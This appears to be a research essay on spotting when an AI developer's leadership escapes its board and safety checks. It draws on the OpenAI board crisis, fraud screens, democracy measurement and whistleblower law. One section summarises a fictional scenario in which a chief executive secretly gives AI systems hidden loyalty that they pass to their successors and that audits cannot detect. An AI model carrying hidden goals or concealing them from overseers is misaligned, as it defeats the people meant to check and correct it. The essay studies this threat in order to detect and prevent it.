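Altman testified that he believes he is honest, and other witnesses supported him. Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the reinstatement, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Taylor's testimony is some evidence about how the new board works, but he wasn't a director during the events in dispute.

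OpenAI's new board also hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion after a loss of trust, concerns about product safety or finances had not caused the dismissal, and Altman's conduct had not required it. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and had documents that outsiders lacked, so its finding deserves weight. But the summary was published by the company that employed Altman, and without the full report, outsiders can't check how WilmerHale treated the safety review that Murati described.

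The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman misled his board. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that jurors took under two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* explains that the jury was advisory and that the judge agreed the claims were late and dismissed them.

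### Capture, failed check or misjudged firing

Toner's testimony is the best support for calling this an attempted capture. She told the court that the pattern behind the dismissal involved Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Together with the missing notice, the disputed safety review and the campaign against one of his overseers, this looks much like the sequence in the states. Most of the directors who had tried to restrain him were gone afterwards, and Antena 3 reports that Murati testified that he then kept telling different people different things.

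However, the evidence that Altman gained lasting control is weak. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board. Altman did not get his board seat back until the WilmerHale review had ended. Zico Kolter's safety committee has since twice asked OpenAI to delay a model. Altman came out of the crisis stronger, partly because everyone had seen how much damage dismissing him would do, but that doesn't mean nobody can overrule him.

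Much of the evidence also fits a misjudged firing. Murati, the source of many of the complaints, testified that her issues with Altman were "very much around management", according to Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'*. She supported his return and blamed the chaos on how the directors handled the dismissal. Khaleej Times adds that she pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. Her role is hard to interpret, though, because by Field's account she discussed Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's initial decision.

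The reading that assumes the least about anyone's motives is that a check on Altman failed. The board had the formal power to dismiss him and used it, but it couldn't uphold its decision against employees and an investor who could take the company's value elsewhere. This can be true whether the directors were wrong to fire him or had good reasons and explained them badly. The failure doesn't show that Altman had planned it, and he didn't openly defy the board in the strict sense, since the directors gave way under pressure from other people.

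A chief executive who knows that staff and investors would follow him if he left has less need to weaken the board quietly first. Like a president with a loyal legislature, he might risk open defiance sooner. So observers should find out early whom the staff would back in a dispute, and whether investors have already said what they would do.

### A provisional order

The order below is a hypothesis based on evidence from states, one disputed crisis at OpenAI, and partial cases at other companies and banks. Since nobody has established a completed capture at an AGI developer, the lead times mostly measure the time until a crisis, closure or collapse, not until the checks stopped working. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

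| Signal, roughly earliest first | Likely lead time | Visibility | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors learn of major decisions late or not at all | Six months to more than a year | Directors, if something exposes the gap; outsiders almost never | OpenAI, 2022–2023; early loss of oversight in states |
| An oversight team's requests fail while other teams' succeed | About six months | The team and senior executives | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
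| A rule change gives one person or faction more discretion | Weeks to more than a year | Anyone, once somebody publishes or finds the text | xAI's change of status; Anthropic's listing |
| A safety leader leaves and the post disappears or loses its independence | Months to years | The public, usually within days | OpenAI in 2024; the British bank HBOS |
| Outside testers lose access, or their terms narrow | Weeks to months | Testers at once; the public when they report it | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026 |
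| Leadership claims an exemption from a rule that it says it follows | Weeks to months | Whoever checks the claim | Murati's account; legalistic noncompliance in states |
| Leadership tries to remove a particular overseer | About a month | Other directors; outsiders after the event | The dispute over Toner |
| Open defiance | Days, or none | Everybody | Defiance of court orders in states |

The sign in the first row comes early because a leader who controls what directors hear may never need to fight them. An attempt to remove an overseer probably comes late, because it suggests that she has learned something or used her powers and that quieter methods have failed. It's alarming, but it also shows that at least one check was still working.

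The middle rows could come in a different order. At OpenAI, the problems with compute became worse after the board crisis, so they couldn't have warned anyone about it, but they did come before the closure of the team. A developer can go through several of these sequences, and a late signal in one may be an early signal in the next.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. People looked closely at OpenAI's failure to notify its board before launching ChatGPT because a crisis followed, while other companies may have surprised their boards with a product launch and never made the news. OpenAI staff also expected ChatGPT to be much less successful than it was, so carelessness is a plausible explanation for the silence. The order in which signals appear doesn't show how often each one appears at a healthy developer.

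The hypothesis would lose support if independent, well-informed directors at several developers were removed without any earlier trouble, or if leaders openly defied their boards before restricting information or replacing anyone. Observers can prepare to test this by recording both when each signal occurred and when they learned of it. At OpenAI, these dates were often years apart.

The table is more useful as a guide to what to look for next than as a countdown, because a leader can skip stages and the first signal outsiders see may be one near the bottom. If news breaks that a director is under pressure to resign, for instance, a journalist could ask her when she last received a safety report she hadn't asked for, and whether any team has recently claimed an exemption from review.

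### A takeover that would leave almost no trace

Everything in the table assumes that a leader has to overcome resistance from other people. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast scenario, has written a story in which a leader mostly doesn't have to. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will take control of its AI away from him. By then, AI systems do most of the company's research. He has them secretly made loyal to him, and they pass that loyalty on to their successors.

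The story rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check which goals a system has.
- One company has a commanding lead.
- Its chief executive is willing to seize power when he can.

The group acknowledges a tension between the first two, because a company that can't check a system's goals will have trouble knowing whether it set them successfully. It also thinks the first may well be false. If so, the chief executive could end up with systems that only seem to serve him, and outsiders couldn't tell them from systems that do. Team members' guesses at the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI, provided that AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2 to 20 percent. These guesses aren't based on data, and they cover a much larger event than the capture of a company.

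In the decisive step, a few compliant employees grant some access under cover of a confidential security investigation, without a board vote, an amended charter or a dismissal. Most of them needn't know what the access is for. A director who asked for every safety report would find no sign of this, because the reports would be accurate as far as their writers knew. Testers with full access could also pass the model.

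After the takeover, the institutional signs improve. The government creates an oversight committee, company decisions go to a vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. An observer using the table above would record several checks growing stronger and might conclude that the danger had passed. Rival executives suspect the chief executive, but their audits find nothing and officials attribute their complaints to envy.

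The scenario is fictional and depends on an AI company being careless in ways that a real one might not be. The authors blame weak monitoring and security, and they argue that this kind of takeover would be considerably easier to prevent than a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive, before AI systems can conceal their goals and align their successors. They also suggest requiring powerful systems used inside the company to follow the same published rules as the ones it sells.

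These proposals also suggest the few signs that might appear before open defiance. In the story, the chief executive already has a private AI system that refuses nothing and keeps no record of their conversations, and he collects extra permissions in the month before he acts. Someone has to approve exemptions like that, so a director could ask every quarter who, including executives, can use the company's strongest models without logging, and who approved it. An outsider could at least ask whether anyone is supposed to have that access.

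## Combine the signals and set thresholds

A director might ask who can use the strongest models without logging and get a vague answer. She then has to decide how much that adds to last year's amendment and the safety chief's resignation in spring, neither of which proves anything alone. People judge this badly by intuition because they add up whatever worries them and forget how often the same things happen at healthy companies. Putting numbers on the signals can't make up for missing evidence, but it requires an observer to state how strong she thinks each signal is.

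### Update the odds one signal at a time

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that capture is under way at a developer. As odds, that is 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The observer multiplies the odds by each signal's likelihood ratio, then converts the final odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

If safety chiefs leave in 20 percent of years without capture and 30 percent of years when capture is under way, the likelihood ratio for a departure is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. An amendment that lets the chief executive veto the safety committee's decisions, passed over the committee's objection, might happen in 2 percent of years without capture and 20 percent of years with it, for a ratio of 10.

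| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.053 | 5% |
| The safety chief leaves | 1.5 | 0.079 | 7% |
| The amendment passes | 10 | 0.53 | 34% |
| Both, if independent | 15 | 0.79 | 44% |
| Both, if the amendment also abolished her post | 11 | 0.58 | 37% |

The resignation is only weak evidence of a takeover, although it would probably get more press coverage than the amendment. The amendment is stronger evidence because such amendments are rare at companies where nothing is wrong.

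An observer can multiply the two ratios only if one event doesn't make the other more likely, whether or not capture is under way. If the amendment abolished the safety chief's post, she would probably have left with or without a capture. Once the observer knows about the amendment, her exit might be only 1.1 times as likely under capture as without it, which makes the total 37 percent instead of 44.

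A signal's absence is also evidence. A year without such an amendment lowers the 5 percent estimate to about 4 percent. But absence is evidence only if the observer would have seen the signal. If outsiders never learn when management withholds safety reports from directors, hearing of no such case should not change their estimate.

The 5 percent starting estimate is the weakest number here. Someone who started at 1 percent would reach 13 percent after both signals, and someone who started at 10 percent would pass 60 percent. Two people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether to act, so each should write down their starting estimate.

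### Why counting signals misleads

Counting indicators is simpler, and real warning systems do it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control to AI that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. One criterion for Level 3 is two or more indicators in the same system, and one criterion for Level 4 is three or more in a single case. The scale also considers how widespread and harmful the incidents are. But a count treats every indicator as equally informative, and it doesn't show how many would appear by chance.

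If ten independent signals each appear in 20 percent of innocent years, the chance of seeing none in an innocent year is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11 percent. The chance of seeing exactly one is 27 percent and exactly two is 30 percent, which leaves 32 percent for three or more. An observer who raises an alarm at three signals would therefore average 1.6 false alarms a year across five innocent developers.

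A stricter rule reduces the false alarms but misses more captures. If each signal appears in 40 percent of capture years, the rules compare like this:

| Alarm rule | Innocent years that trigger it | Capture years that trigger it | False alarms a year across five innocent developers | Probability of capture after an alarm, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more signals | 32% | 83% | 1.6 | 12% |
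| Four or more | 12% | 62% | 0.6 | 21% |
| Five or more | 3% | 37% | 0.2 | 37% |

This calculation still makes the stricter rules look better than they are, because signals at real companies come in clusters. Suppose one innocent year in five is turbulent, perhaps because of a stock market listing or a security breach, and each signal appears in 60 percent of turbulent years and 10 percent of calm ones. Each signal still appears in 20 percent of innocent years overall, but five or more now appear together in about 17 percent of innocent years instead of 3 percent. An observer would mostly be detecting turbulence. OpenAI had a turbulent period of this kind in the summer of 2026, when one attack led to an outside inquiry, tighter access to files and a pause in training.

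Counting signals can also understate a danger. A chief executive openly overruling his board would count as only one signal, which is too few to trigger an alarm under any of these rules.

### What accounting-fraud screens achieve

No one can check a capture score against known captures, but accountants have had many confirmed frauds to learn from. In 1999, the accounting professor Messod Beneish published the best-known screen for earnings manipulation, now called the M-score. It combines eight ratios from a company's accounts, including one that shows whether the money customers owe is growing faster than sales. He weighted the ratios by comparing 74 companies that had manipulated their earnings with more than 2,000 not known to have done so.

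At the most commonly quoted cut-off, the M-score flagged 76 percent of the manipulators and 17.5 percent of the other companies, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. Beneish himself claims only that the model catches about half of manipulators before the public finds out. If 10 companies in 1,000 were manipulating their earnings, the 76 and 17.5 percent rates would produce about 8 correct flags and 173 wrong ones, so roughly 4 percent of the flagged companies would be manipulators.

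The F-score, which Patricia Dechow and three colleagues published in 2011, divides a company's estimated chance of having misstated its accounts by the average chance. With the cut-off at the average, it flagged a little over two-thirds of the companies that had misstated their accounts and more than a third of the rest, so it flagged misstating companies at about twice the rate of the others.

These screens are still useful because an auditor who can examine only a few companies closely does better with the list than without it. Business students at Cornell ran the M-score on Enron in 1998 and recommended selling the shares. The share price kept rising until 2000, so the students looked wrong for two years, but Enron collapsed in 2001.

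A capture screen would have no comparable history of confirmed cases and no standard accounts to work from, so it would probably do no better than the M-score. Even if an observer weights the signals sensibly, she should expect most of her early alarms to be false.

### When every part is normal somewhere

Even a weighted list of signals can miss a danger that comes from how the parts combine. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), the constitutional scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argues that governance checklists fail because a government can build an abusive system from parts that all look reasonable. Each part will pass a checklist that examines them one by one.

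Scheppele's main example was Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose government could answer criticism of almost any law by naming another democracy with a similar one. Its new electoral law replaced two rounds of voting in local districts with one, as in Britain. The governing majority redrew the districts, as majorities do in many American states. In 2014 Orbán's party won about 45 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats.

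In *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, Scheppele also criticises the consultants who advise countries on new constitutions for paying lip service to designing for a particular time and place but otherwise acting as if it were still the 1990s. A list of warning signs drawn from OpenAI's 2023 crisis could become outdated in the same way. People using it would watch for a boardroom fight, which the next leader may arrange to avoid.

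#### Score who gains from the whole package

One reply to Scheppele is to stop scoring the parts and score the result. An observer lists every change to a developer's checks over a fixed period, including changes that went against the leadership, and writes down who gained from each. She then asks which decisions one person or faction can now make without anyone else's consent that they couldn't make before. Anthropic's stock market listing is a good trial, because most of its terms are ordinary somewhere:

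| Term or change | Where it is ordinary | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| The founders hold 50.1 percent of general votes | Other founder-led technology companies | The founders |
| An executive sits on the nominating committee | Listed companies that one holder controls | The founders |
| Big commercial partners hold mostly non-voting stock | Companies that want capital without interference | The founders |
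| The trust still elects four of seven directors | Almost nowhere | Nobody; it is unchanged |
| METR staff get access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Almost nowhere | Outside evaluators |

The combination matters more than any single term, because together the terms leave the founders one friendly director short of a board majority. Combining them also shows that giving the founders the power to change the trust on their own would complete a capture.

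The same method gives a less clear answer for OpenAI. Since 2024 Sam Altman has left the safety committee, which has gained the power to halt releases. The safety merger gave Mark Chen and Mia Glaese more discretion, and Greg Brockman kept the product responsibilities he had taken over from Fidji Simo. Counting resignations and dismissals would make OpenAI look worse than Anthropic, but counting gains in power makes it look better, because no single person collected them. However, Chen, Glaese and Brockman all work under Altman. If they are his faction, most of the gains went to one group.

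So the reply to Scheppele works only if an observer says who belongs to the faction before adding up its gains, and chooses the period before knowing which one looks worst. Executives at any fast-growing company also gain power over most periods, so the observer has to ask whether they took that power from a check on them or gained it by having more staff to manage.

Averaging the parts of a score can also hide a serious weakness in one of them. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that when a system needs all of several features, their scores should be multiplied instead. Suppose a board scores 1 for formal power, 0.9 for independence and 0.2 for information. The average is 0.7, which looks healthy. The product is 0.18, which better reflects the weakness of a board that knows almost nothing.

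### Count facts or ask experts

Someone still has to judge what counts as independence, or whether a briefing was adequate. Political scientists disagree sharply about how far to trust experts with these judgements.

The ratings that show a recent worldwide decline in democracy rely heavily on experts' answers to questions such as whether an election was free and fair. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at facts that take little judgement to record, such as whether governing parties lose elections. Since 2000, their index of 12 such indicators has generally kept rising slowly while expert ratings have slipped. The rate at which leaders evade term limits showed no clear trend. Leaders reached the legal limit in 234 cases between 2000 and 2018. They made a serious attempt to get round it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34.

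Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become gloomier as the press wrote more about backsliding, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that don't show up in simple facts. They think gloom explains at least part of the gap, and they want stronger evidence from anyone who claims a global decline.

#### The critics' case

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom run the V-Dem ratings, reply that a fact can be easy to record and still mislead. Anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, but North Korea would pass that test. Term limits can mislead too. Rafael Correa abolished Ecuador's so that he could run again, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralised power. Knutsen and colleagues also object that the index gives equal weight to term limits and the right to vote, and that 43 percent of its yearly country records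 lack at least a quarter of the indicators.

They then checked their own data for signs that the experts had become more pessimistic in general. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. General pessimism would not produce that pattern. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had revised their earlier scores, and the revisions were not skewed towards pessimism.

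Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is more pessimistic, they gave their country 0.31, and the others gave theirs 0.35. That difference could be chance. The experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, and thinking about the decline of democracy apparently made them more pessimistic even on that unrelated subject. Those asked about the world first gave restaurants 0.63 and the others gave 0.71, a larger difference that is unlikely to be chance.

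Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global trends from influencing their judgment of the country they know. But they are testing their own project, and one survey question is a weak imitation of years of headlines. Their margin of error for the democracy question is also wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for restaurants. Helmke and Rau, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, found no sign of the suspected bias in 19 rounds of surveys on American democracy, though they couldn't test for it directly.

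In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng reply that none of their critics disputes their finding on electoral competition. They ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if those leaders really have weakened their opponents' rights. They also accept that both explanations may be partly true.

#### What this means for scoring companies

Companies are harder to score than countries, whether the scores come from recorded facts or expert ratings. A careful leader will leave the most easily recorded facts, such as the number of independent directors, unchanged. Few people are qualified to judge AI developers, and those who are read the same news and have often worked for a developer or a competitor. A few bad ratings have little effect on an average across about 200 countries, but with five developers, a change in the raters' mood after one scandal could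 alter every score.

Some of the methods from the dispute transfer well:

- Ask narrow questions with written definitions, as V-Dem does. "Did the safety committee get the final test results at least a week before release?" leaves less room for mood than "Is the board independent?"
- Add a question about something irrelevant, such as the quality of customer support. If raters mark that down after a safety scandal as well, the scandal has probably coloured their other answers.
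- Have the same raters score an old case again each year. If their marks for OpenAI in 2023 keep falling, their standards have changed.
- Publish how far the raters disagree, and mark unknown items as unknown instead of giving them a middling score.

Little and Meng's question about whether incumbents still lose elections can also be adapted to AGI developers. A leader who has escaped the checks should stop being refused, so an observer can record how often a check refuses something the developer's leadership wanted. Zico Kolter's two formal requests for delay are examples. A fall in refusals is ambiguous, as with OpenAI's merged safety teams, but it is a reason to examine the other signals more closely.

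Keeping the facts and the ratings separate is better than blending them into one number. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to measuring backsliding, notes that records of individual events show in detail what happened but are hard to add up into comparable scores. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, gives a method for mapping observable facts onto expert scores, but the method needs far more cases than AI development offers. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow 2025) suggests treating objectivity as coherence. For a company, that would mean trusting a conclusion more when the records and the raters support it separately.

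### Gaming, fatigue and wrong accusations

Once observers publish their indicators, leaders can work around them. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud based on the second digit of reported vote counts, because officials who invent numbers tend to repeat digits. After researchers discussed the test in public, officials could randomise the digits, and the test became less accurate. Different people running it would still get the same answer, so the loss of accuracy is easy to miss.

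The best defence against a leader who games the indicators is to choose ones that are hard to fake. A chief executive can easily add meetings to a safety committee's calendar, but if he keeps a stubborn head of safety in her post to avoid setting off an alarm, he has also kept someone who can object. Observers could also keep their thresholds private, but then nobody else could tell whether they had changed the thresholds after the event. To make changes detectable, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the file that contains the thresholds and release the file a year later. Any change to the file would change the fingerprint.

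People stop paying attention when there are too many alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85 to 99 percent of alarms from hospital equipment needed no clinical response. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents in three and a half years, 80 of them fatal, and named staff becoming desensitized to alarms as a common factor. Directors and journalists who hear 1.6 false warnings a year about AI companies would probably start ignoring them too.

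A false public accusation does more damage than a false alarm that stays private. It can expose an employee who shared information in confidence, give the company a reason to shut out testers, and lead to a libel suit. It can also strengthen the person accused. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that Altman had not been candid, but gave few details. He returned to his job within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The charge then became harder to repeat, whether or not it was fair.

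The threshold for an action can be based on how much good it would do if capture is under way (B) and how much harm it would do if it isn't (H). The action is worthwhile when the probability of capture is above H ÷ (H + B). Beneish reasoned similarly when he chose his cut-off, assuming that missing a manipulator costs an investor 20 to 30 times as much as wrongly flagging an honest company. Asking a polite question does almost no harm, so it needs little evidence.

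### A procedure

**Observers of AI companies should fix their list of warning signs and the thresholds in advance.** Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* offers a model. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus track 37 specific events that would indicate democratic erosion in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and 11 have happened. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists, also adjusts its experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. Observers of AI companies should likewise record whether each warning proved right and correct for any consistent bias.

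Observers should weight each signal by its likelihood ratio, which is the percentage of capture years in which it appears divided by the percentage of innocent years in which it appears. They should write down both percentages, because people find it easier to call a signal "alarming" than to say how often it occurs at healthy companies. Signals with a common cause should count as one. Where nobody knows the percentages, a range is more honest than a single figure.

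**It helps to ask for an innocent explanation and a date by which someone can check it.** Suppose the company says that the departed safety chief's post is empty because it is looking for a good successor, and that it will appoint one with the same powers by 1 March. Suppose also that innocent companies keep such promises 90 percent of the time and captured ones 40 percent. If the company keeps its promise, the 7 percent probability of capture falls to about 3 percent. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 32 percent, because the likelihood ratio is 6 (60 divided by 10), which makes the missed date far stronger evidence than the resignation was.

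**Each level needs a matching action.** Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their levels should help organisations agree on responses, but their table of definitions doesn't list who should do what at each level. The thresholds below come from the cost formula, with invented figures. For simplicity, they assume that every action does 15 units of good if capture is under way.

| Probability of capture | Action | Harm if nothing is wrong |
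|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Keep recording | None |
| 6% to 25% | Ask the company a question in private | 1 unit |
| 25% to 40% | Ask in writing for documents and an explanation, with a deadline, and copy in the independent directors | 5 units |
| 40% to 75% | Make a formal demand for records, or ask a regulator to make one | 10 units |
| Above 75% | Accuse a named person in public | 45 units |

In the opening example, the safety chief's exit alone justifies a question, and the amendment alone justifies a written request. Together they justify a formal demand if they were independent, but not if the amendment caused the exit, so it is worth finding out why she left before sending the demand. An observer would need signals with a combined likelihood ratio of 57 to raise the probability from 5 to 75 percent, and ordinary institutional signals will rarely be that strong.

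Anyone using the table should choose her own figures and have somebody sympathetic to the company challenge them. She should also lower the probability when new evidence is reassuring. For example, if the new safety chief arrives on time and the documents show that the committee kept its powers, she should revise her estimate, tell everyone she alerted, and keep the episode in the log as a false alarm.

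## Decide who can watch from outside, and by what right

Very few people can make an AI developer answer questions, so an observer who thinks the evidence justifies a formal demand for records has to find someone with the right to make one. The best evidence on who tends to notice trouble first comes from corporate fraud, which executives also try to hide from boards, auditors and regulators.

### Who finds corporate fraud

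Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13 percent each, and auditors in 10 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, did so in only 7 percent.

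These shares probably cover only the frauds detected by external sources, because they add up to about 100 percent. Business Ethics (2010) reports that external sources, which include employees, detected 152 of the 216 frauds and companies' internal governance detected the other 64. Employees would then have exposed about 26 frauds, or 12 percent of the total, while internal governance found more than twice as many. This suggests that a working board is worth more than any one of the watchers who might replace it.

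Employees do well because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas an investor or a lawyer has to look for it. The media's share of the credit rises from 13 to 24 percent when cases are weighted by the size of fines and settlements. But Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when an article gave no source, named or anonymous. Much of the important reporting on AI developers, such as Fortune's story about Superalignment's compute, relied on insiders, so the same rule would credit it to employees.

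Among whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Some said they wouldn't do it again. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a difference, although their data ended only two years later. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, employees uncovered 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

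A new duty may also make people look harder. Auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6 to 24 percent after a 2002 auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had just frightened the profession, so the increase can't all be due to the standard.

Fraud is an imperfect comparison for capture, which can be lawful and which investors may like. Fraud is illegal, and share prices fell by about 20 percent in the two days around its exposure, so somebody usually had a reason to sue. The sample also contains only frauds that came to light, so it can't show who would have found the rest.

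### What employees can report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, these employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the company's own compliance staff, and their employer may not retaliate. If it does, they can sue, and recover their legal fees if they win.

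The law does not mention capture. It generally protects employees who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A memo showing that the chief executive has taken over a committee's power to waive safety tests would rarely meet that standard.

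The other ground is more useful because a covered employee could report a breach of the law without proving that anybody is in danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they change it materially, they have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An executive who secretly exempts himself from the framework could therefore put the company in breach. The more precisely a framework specifies who decides what, the more kinds of takeover would violate it.

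Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the employer must update the employee on its investigation every month and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter. The law excludes any officer or director whom the report accuses from receiving them. This gives a board that otherwise hears only from management a second source of information, though somebody in management will probably write the summary.

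The protection has several gaps:

- It covers safety staff, so an accountant who notices a secret compute budget may have to rely on other laws.
- It doesn't list journalists or outside researchers among the people an employee can safely tell. Ryan Greenblatt, who exchanged Signal messages with OpenAI staff before the dismissals of October 2026, would not qualify.
- It offers no reward, which was the incentive that seemed to matter most in the fraud cases.
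- The public can't see the reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests, according to CalMatters.

Luskin (2025) calls the law a step forward but argues that its whistleblower protections fall short.

#### The European channel

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, runs an online whistleblower tool. Anyone who learned of a problem through work can use it, including contractors and suppliers, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Reports can be anonymous. Members of the public can use a separate complaint tool, but PPC Land, a trade publication, says they must identify themselves.

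eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that whistleblowers should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is quick enough for a slow change, such as a cut to a safety team's compute. It's too slow for a director whom the chief executive is trying to remove this month.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute warns that some member states have not fully implemented the directive behind this protection. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but the directive would do little for her if her American employer fired her.

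American employees who want a reward might go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of sanctions over $1 million. They would need evidence that the company broke securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its trust or its safety committee. Even a large reward may not persuade an employee who owns millions of dollars of the company's stock.

### What regulators can demand

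Regulators can compel answers, but each has a right to only part of the picture.

| Rule or agreement | Status | What the developer must do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow a published framework; report serious incidents and summaries of internal-use risks to the state | The framework, but not the reports |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Give the AI Office documents and access to models when it asks | Little, until the office announces a decision |
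| OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general | In force since October 2025 | Give notice of governance changes; meet California's attorney general every quarter | The commitments, but not the meetings |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | The plans |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Nothing that a court could enforce | The promises |

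California's attorney general is the best placed of these officials. He can demand answers from OpenAI under its restructuring agreement, receive employees' reports under SB 53 and seek penalties if a developer breaks the law. He is also suing OpenAI. But his rights over Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are much narrower, because none of them signed an agreement like OpenAI's. An elected official may also lose interest or be voted out.

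California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The state may therefore learn about models that the company never releases, which outside testers often miss. The office would still be relying on the company's own account, and its expertise is in disasters rather than corporate control.

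The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers, including fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It seems unlikely to start with fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which let it ask questions without opening a case. A company can use such a dialogue to fix an honest mistake or to gain time.

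Most of the AI Act's rules for these companies concern models, but the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also asks them to define who oversees serious risks and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office therefore has grounds to ask four major developers how much compute their oversight teams get, which no outsider can measure. It would have to treat the question as important and compare the answers from year to year.

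The White House accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue a company for breaking these commitments, but an observer can check whether each company has named an auditor and who sits on its committee. A missing name would mean little in the first few months but would be a stronger warning sign after a year.

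#### Private certifiers

Government agencies often lack the staff to inspect a frontier developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers instead. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would get protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with its models.

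Ball also argues for regulating companies rather than individual models, since models change too quickly for fixed definitions to last. That would help detect capture, because a certifier could examine how a company makes decisions as well as what its latest model can do. If certifiers published their lists of members, a company that left would have to explain why it had given up legal protection.

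The weakness is that several certifiers would compete for the same few customers. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but each certifier would know that a strict report could cost it a large share of its income. The developers most likely to have something to hide could also choose not to be certified.

### What a stock market listing reveals

The four-day deadline for disclosing a director's resignation also applies to most other events that a listed American company must announce on a public form called an 8-K. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* describes several that bear on capture:

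- A director resigns over a disagreement, or the company removes her for cause. If she writes a letter about it, the company must publish the letter.
- The chief executive, president, finance chief or another top officer joins or leaves.
- The company amends its charter or bylaws without having already announced the change in a proxy statement.
- The company waives part of its ethics code for a top officer.
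- Control of the company changes hands, including through arrangements about who elects directors.

Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are subject to these rules. OpenAI is the main exception. It has delayed its IPO, so outsiders will go without these filings for at least several more months (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

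#### What a company need not file

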